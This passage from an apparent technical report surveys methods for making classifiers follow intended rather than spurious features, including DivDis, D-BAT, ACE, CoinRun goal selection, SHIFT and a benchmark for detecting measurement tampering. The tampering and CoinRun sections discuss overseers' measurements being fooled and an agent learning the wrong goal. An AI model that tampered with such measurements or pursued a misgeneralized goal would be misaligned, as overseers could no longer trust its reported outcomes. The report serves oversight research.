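Suppose one photographer took 95% of the waterbird pictures over water and another took 80%. In both collections, the supervisor labels every waterbird over water correctly but calls 60% of those on land "landbird". The supervisor therefore labels 97% of waterbirds correctly in one collection and 88% in the other, so the relation between bird and label is unstable. The relation is stable when the background is also given, because the supervisor is correct for 100% of waterbirds over water and 40% of those on land in both collections. IRM would therefore keep the background, because it is needed to predict the supervisor's mistakes. This failure comes from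 the principle itself and would occur even if the IRMv1 penalty had no weaknesses.

If different supervisors labeled different environments, their errors could show up as a relation that changes between environments. But a strict invariance constraint might then reject the intended feature too, because its relation to the labels would also change.

### When the student can still surpass its teacher

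A teacher's wrong labels do less damage when they result partly from chance in its training. In Liu and colleagues' regression model, the teacher could represent the correct answer but makes errors because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels.

Let η_ℓ be the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data and η_u its share of the unlabelled data. Suppose the teacher and student represent the group feature in unrelated ways and there are enough pseudolabels. Then the part of the error on a balanced test set that is due to group imbalance is proportional to (0.5 − η_ℓ)² for the teacher and (η_u − η_ℓ)² for the student. When both shares are 0.05, these values are 0.2025 for the teacher and 0 for the student. Balancing the unlabelled data (η_u = 0.5) raises the student's value to 0.2025, which removes its advantage in this part of the error. When η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_u = 0.1, the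 teacher's value is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09, so the student can end up worse than the teacher if the groups differ enough.

Experiments with pretrained image networks on four datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher's data were balanced, more minority examples among the unlabelled images increased the student's gain over the teacher. When the teacher's data kept their original imbalance, balancing the unlabelled images reduced the gain.

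Liu and colleagues also propose a correction that uses no group labels. They first train the student on the pseudolabels as usual, then retrain it on only the examples where it is most confident. The retraining uses generalized cross-entropy, the same loss that Learning from Failure uses for its first network. Here it limits the influence of pseudolabels to which the student assigns low probability.

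Average accuracy was higher than with ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and imbalance. In all three exceptions, the teacher was trained on imbalanced data and the unlabelled images were balanced. On Waterbirds, the mean relative improvement was 7.0% in average accuracy and 21.1% in worst-group accuracy. With an imbalanced teacher, the selection tends to discard minority examples, which brings the mix closer to that of the teacher's training data. Part of the gain therefore comes from avoiding inputs that the teacher labels badly. Retraining can't correct an error that the student has learned with confidence.

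### What still works with limited knowledge

Methods that infer groups or environments from pooled inputs and labels fail in one of the two histories, unless someone adds an assumption about which feature the first model learned. Supplying the environments or groups doesn't help IRM or group DRO if the supervisor makes the same errors in all of them and those errors make up most of the labels for some kind of input.

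Other cases are a matter of degree. If only 15 of the 50 birds on land had wrong labels, equal weighting would favor the right answer 35 to 15, but it would also raise the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 1.5% to 15%. ZIN can tolerate some violation of its conditions, as with climate, and weak-to-strong training can average out errors that aren't correlated with the features the student uses.

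Some corrections need a judgement that is easier than labelling the difficult inputs. A supervisor who mislabels waterbirds on land may still know that moving a bird doesn't change its species. An editor could paste each of the 50 birds onto water, where this supervisor labels correctly, and copy the new label back to the original photograph. This works only if the edit is clean and the supervisor is right about what it preserves. Removing a concept direction during training requires a similar judgement that the concept should not matter. Choosing an auxiliary variable can also require judging that it has no direct influence on the labels. A supervisor who can't make such a judgement in advance may still be able to choose between several trained classifiers after seeing where they disagree.

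## Finding candidate invariances and choosing among them

Several methods produce a few candidate classifiers, goals or features and let a person choose among them. If one classifier labels a gull in a forest a waterbird and another labels it a landbird, someone who has never thought about backgrounds may still know which is right. The choice adds information that the training data lack, so the impossibility result for pooled data doesn't rule these methods out.

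### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head is a classifier that uses the same shared features. All the heads have to fit the labelled data, but they should make different predictions on a second, unlabelled set, drawn from the conditions where the model will be used. With f_i as head i, the training loss is

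Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i R(f_i).

L is the ordinary loss on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. R measures how far a head's mix of predicted classes is from an expected mix, which keeps a head from giving every unlabelled example the same label.

Suppose the labelled data are the 4,555 Waterbirds photographs with matching backgrounds. A head that relies on the bird and a head that relies on the background both classify all of them correctly. If half the birds of each kind appear on each background in the unlabelled photographs, the two heads' predictions there are independent and their mutual information, I, is zero. Two heads that both rely on the background have a mutual information of 0.69, the maximum for two equally common classes. The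 mutual information is also 0.69 if one head always gives the opposite answer to the other on the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because such a pair would disagree on every unlabelled photograph while relying on the same feature.

The supervisor can choose a head by labeling the examples on which the heads differ most, labeling a random sample, or comparing heatmaps of the image regions that each head relies on. The heatmaps can come from the original training images, so this option needs no new labels.

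A more common way to choose what to label is to pick the examples a single model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails when the data contain spurious correlations, because the model can be confidently wrong. For example, a classifier that uses only the background is as confident about a waterbird on land as about a landbird on land, so its uncertainty gives no reason to label the waterbird, even though two heads that follow different features disagree on it.

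### How many labels the choice takes

Lee and colleagues derive a bound for random labels from Hoeffding's inequality. To choose the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ)/Δ²

labels, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. In the balanced Waterbirds example, the bird head makes no errors and the background head is wrong half the time, so Δ is 0.5. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 36 labels for two heads. Ten heads with the same gap would need 48, but two heads with a gap of only 0.1 would need 877.

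Choosing between heads takes fewer labels if the supervisor labels only examples on which the heads disagree. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right on each such example, so a single label is enough if one head is always right. If the better head is right on 80% of the disagreements, it will be right on most of a random sample of five 94% of the time. In an experiment on images that joined a handwritten digit to a car or truck, one label on a disagreement was enough to find the head that recognized the vehicle, while 32 were enough when the images to label were chosen at random.

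But the heads may disagree on the examples that the supervisor labels badly. The supervisor in the previous section called 60% of waterbirds on land "landbird". If the heads disagree about such birds, the majority of five labels favours the background head 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels does so about 98% of the time. Heatmaps may help this supervisor see that one head relies on the water, but attribution maps can also highlight features that a model doesn't use.

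### Results on fully correlated data

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the training sets of standard benchmarks. They used the original validation sets as unlabelled data and chose between two heads using 16 labels. The CelebA task here is to recognize an open mouth, with lipstick as the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
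|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.0 | 57.0 | 22.8 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 26.5 | 51.2 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 59.3 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 85.6 | 71.5 |

The other three methods had neither the unlabelled data nor the 16 labels, and two of them work by giving more weight to exceptions, which these training sets don't contain. In a fairer comparison, ERM and DFR (which retrains the last layer) also received the extra labelled examples. DivDis with 4 labels did better than either with 128. Choosing between two ordinary networks in the same way gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so most of the gain came from training the heads to disagree.

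Waterbirds suits DivDis unusually well because bird and background are independent in its validation set, as the DivDis loss assumes. On another CelebA task, where the model must recognize wavy hair and the spurious feature is high cheekbones, DivDis scored 67.1%, below both ERM (71.9%) and group DRO (83.7%).

The gain was also small on chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which show a drain used to treat it. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. For this test, the researchers sampled equal numbers of unlabelled images with and without a drain, which required knowing about the drains.

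Sometimes none of the heads learns the intended feature. Lee and colleagues combined four small pictures into each image, and any one of the four was enough to predict the label in training. They trained four heads and recorded the best head's accuracy for each kind of picture:

| Picture | Best of four DivDis heads | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 75.1 | 89.7 |
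| Item of clothing | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| Photograph of an object | 53.4 | 68.7 |

If the photograph were the intended feature, every head would perform close to chance. The selection step would still return one of them, so the supervisor should also check that the chosen head is accurate enough to use.

### How much disagreement to ask for

In D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed at about the same time, separate models train one after another. The first trains by ERM. The second fits the same labelled data, with an added penalty on each unlabelled example,

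−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the first of two classes. If the first model's probability for "waterbird" is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when the second model's is also 0.9, and 0.20 when it is 0.1. The second model therefore gives an estimate of how wrong the first could be on new data, given that both fit the labels. Pagliardini and colleagues found it unstable to train both models at once. Afterwards, the user can select a model with a few labels, or average the models to get uncertain predictions wherever they disagree.

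The D-BAT penalty is lowest when the models disagree on every unlabelled example, whereas DivDis favours independent heads. Neither preference suits data in which exceptions are rare. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and 10% of the new photographs have mismatched backgrounds. The bird classifier and the background classifier agree on 90% of the photographs, and their mutual information is 0.37 nats. DivDis would give a lower loss to a pair of heads that disagreed on half the photographs, even though no such pair has one head that follows the bird and another that follows the background.

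In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), the user sets the minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the heads should disagree. With two heads, 1,000 unlabelled examples and a minimum of 10%, the method, ACE, finds the 50 examples most likely to get "waterbird" from the first head and "landbird" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to make those disagreements more confident and leaves them free to agree on the other 900.

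Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six fully correlated datasets while varying how often the two features disagreed in the unlabelled data. ACE with a minimum of 10% was the best method when the features disagreed on 10% of examples, but it got worse as they disagreed more often. With a minimum of 50%, ACE was best when they disagreed on at least 50% of examples and did poorly below that. DivDis was at its best at 50%, and D-BAT at 100%. The user therefore still has to judge how often the features will disagree, although Daniels and colleagues also try to infer this from the validation loss. They used true test labels to match heads to features, so the comparison measures whether the right candidate was present, not whether a supervisor would have picked it.

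These methods need unlabelled data that contain exceptions. If every unlabelled waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, a bird classifier and a background classifier make the same predictions, and the loss can't separate them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need a separate unlabelled set.

### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

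ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in one setting to another where features that used to occur together no longer do. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to a reinforcement learning agent. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, so the reward was consistent with both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of going right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere.

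The procedure had four steps:

1. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps.
2. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training, and produced two candidate reward functions.
3. A person saw a high-scoring image for each candidate and chose between them, which amounts to one bit of feedback.
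4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right without training | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement over standard training. They compare each agent's gain over an untrained agent, which was 16.2 points for their method and 3.6 for standard training. The share of levels completed rose by 12.6 points over standard training, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

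There are other reasons for caution. The ACE agent practised on the new levels and the standard agent didn't, so some of the gain may come from practice. Giving the standard agent the same practice, with a reward for moving right, would have tested this. The person's choice shows which reward is correct, so the abstract's claim that the agent used no new reward information in the new environment fits only the agent that averaged the candidates. The algorithm was proprietary, and the company that developed it took part in the test.

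One bit was enough because there were only two candidates and a picture made the difference obvious. If neither candidate had involved the coin, the person would have had to reject both, and the agent would have needed more exploration or more candidates. Averaging the candidates avoids the choice, but it still requires one of them to involve the coin, and it gives weight to a goal that nobody wants.

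### When a positive measurement has two possible causes

A person can see the coin in CoinRun, but on harder tasks a supervisor may have only indirect measurements of whether something happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a classification problem. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements and a true label that is hidden during training. In a trusted set of easy examples, every measurement matches the true label. In a larger untrusted set, the measurements can all be positive either because the outcome really happened or because something interfered with them. The classifier has to tell these two cases apart.

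On the trusted set, "the outcome happened" and "all the measurements are positive" are fully correlated, as bird and background were in the DivDis experiments. Unlike in those experiments, the supervisor already knows the second rule is the wrong one and can see its value for every untrusted example.

The score is the chance that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one, so guessing gives 0.5. Roger and colleagues used two simple baselines. One fine-tunes a language model on the trusted set alone, and the other fine-tunes it to predict the measurements on all the data. They compared these with several methods that start from a model trained to predict measurements or change how that training works:

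- A consistency probe learns to separate untrusted examples whose measurements conflict from trusted ones, on the assumption that conflict is a sign of interference.
- A "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look less like trusted examples than real positives do.
- Probing after concept erasure projects out the direction that tracks "all the measurements are positive", then fits a new probe on the trusted set.
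- Exclusion fine-tuning leaves out the overall label of untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, since these may be fake.

| Dataset | What the true label records | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether an object is still in a list after a program runs | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories | Whether a plan reaches its profit target | The consistency probe did best but was far from perfect |
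| Text properties | Whether a text meets a stated condition | The consistency probe did best, well short of training on true labels |
| Functions | Whether a program is correct, given that it passes some tests | No method did much better than the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about the code dataset. The four methods come close to a probe trained on the true labels according to its summary table, but not according to its text.

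On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they ranked fake positives above real ones. A rule learned from easy examples can therefore do worse than chance on hard ones. The poor results on functions may simply reflect that the language model predicted neither the measurements nor the true labels well there.

In 2025, Daniels and colleagues reported that ACE was competitive on this benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. ACE treats the untrusted examples as unlabelled data and searches for classifiers that agree on the trusted set and disagree elsewhere.

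The supervisor mainly has to decide which examples to trust. If some trusted examples contain fake positives, their labels support the wrong rule. The probes also can't find the true outcome if the language model doesn't represent it. Without true labels for the hard examples, a supervisor would struggle to notice either problem or to know which method to use. Roger and colleagues had such labels and used them to decide which methods to feature in the paper.

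### Reading a classifier's internal features

A person can also choose among the features inside a single classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call their version of this SHIFT. It needs no examples in which the intended and spurious features disagree, and no unlabelled examples from new conditions either. It has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to break the network's activations into features, and find the ones that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
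2. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, fine-tune the edited classifier on the original training data.

For step 1, removing a feature with activation a changes the loss m by approximately −a ∂m/∂a. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that takes the gradient at ten points between zero and a.

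The researchers tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies used in the IRM experiments. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It relied on 67 features, and they judged 55 of these irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

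The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with fine-tuning | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
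| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The classifier did not return to relying on gender, even though it was fine-tuned on the same biased data. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender accuracy.

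This is the report's strongest result for a supervisor who has no exceptions, but the test was easy in some ways. Marks and colleagues had built the dataset around gender, so they knew what to expect when they read the features. Gender is also easy to recognize in text, and 67 features are few enough to read one by one.

SHIFT fails if a person can't interpret the features. The researchers planned to try it with individual neurons but gave up because essentially none were interpretable. SHIFT can also miss spurious information that the autoencoders don't capture. Their reconstruction error was between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. If the intended feature is missing, removing the irrelevant ones leaves little for the classifier to use, and it might then learn another shortcut during fine-tuning.

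*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) addresses missing features by training specialized autoencoders for rare concepts. It uses both a general and a specialized autoencoder to identify the features used by a Bias in Bios classifier, again with Pythia-70M. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning applies the same kind of judgement to larger models, and does so during training.

### Attributes proposed by a language model

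A language model can also propose candidates in words. For Waterbirds, it might list bill shape, webbed feet, background water and lighting, and the supervisor would mark which should matter. This takes less work than reading internal features and doesn't need a network that has learned each candidate separately. CROME and *RewardExplainer* get their attributes for reward models this way.

Marks and colleagues tested a related approach, concept bottleneck probing, in which the classifier receives only scores for how closely a text matches each concept on a list. Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7%, compared with 24.4% for the original classifier and 76.0% for SHIFT without fine-tuning. If the intended feature is not on the list, the classifier can use it only through listed concepts that happen to correlate with it.

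A list based on a description of the task will usually include sensible features but may omit accidental ones. Few people would expect a photograph's source tag to indicate a horse, and a language model might not either. Showing the language model examples on which two DivDis heads disagree would give it better evidence, though it could still describe the difference wrongly. Each proposed feature therefore needs the flip test with edited pairs before anyone corrects the classifier for it.

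The supervisor also has to judge what a proposed attribute means in practice. "Professional tone" could cover both precise wording and unnecessary jargon, and marking it as relevant would reward both. Looking at edited pairs for each attribute can reveal this kind of ambiguity. The list of attributes doesn't help if the supervisor can't tell which version of a pair is better.
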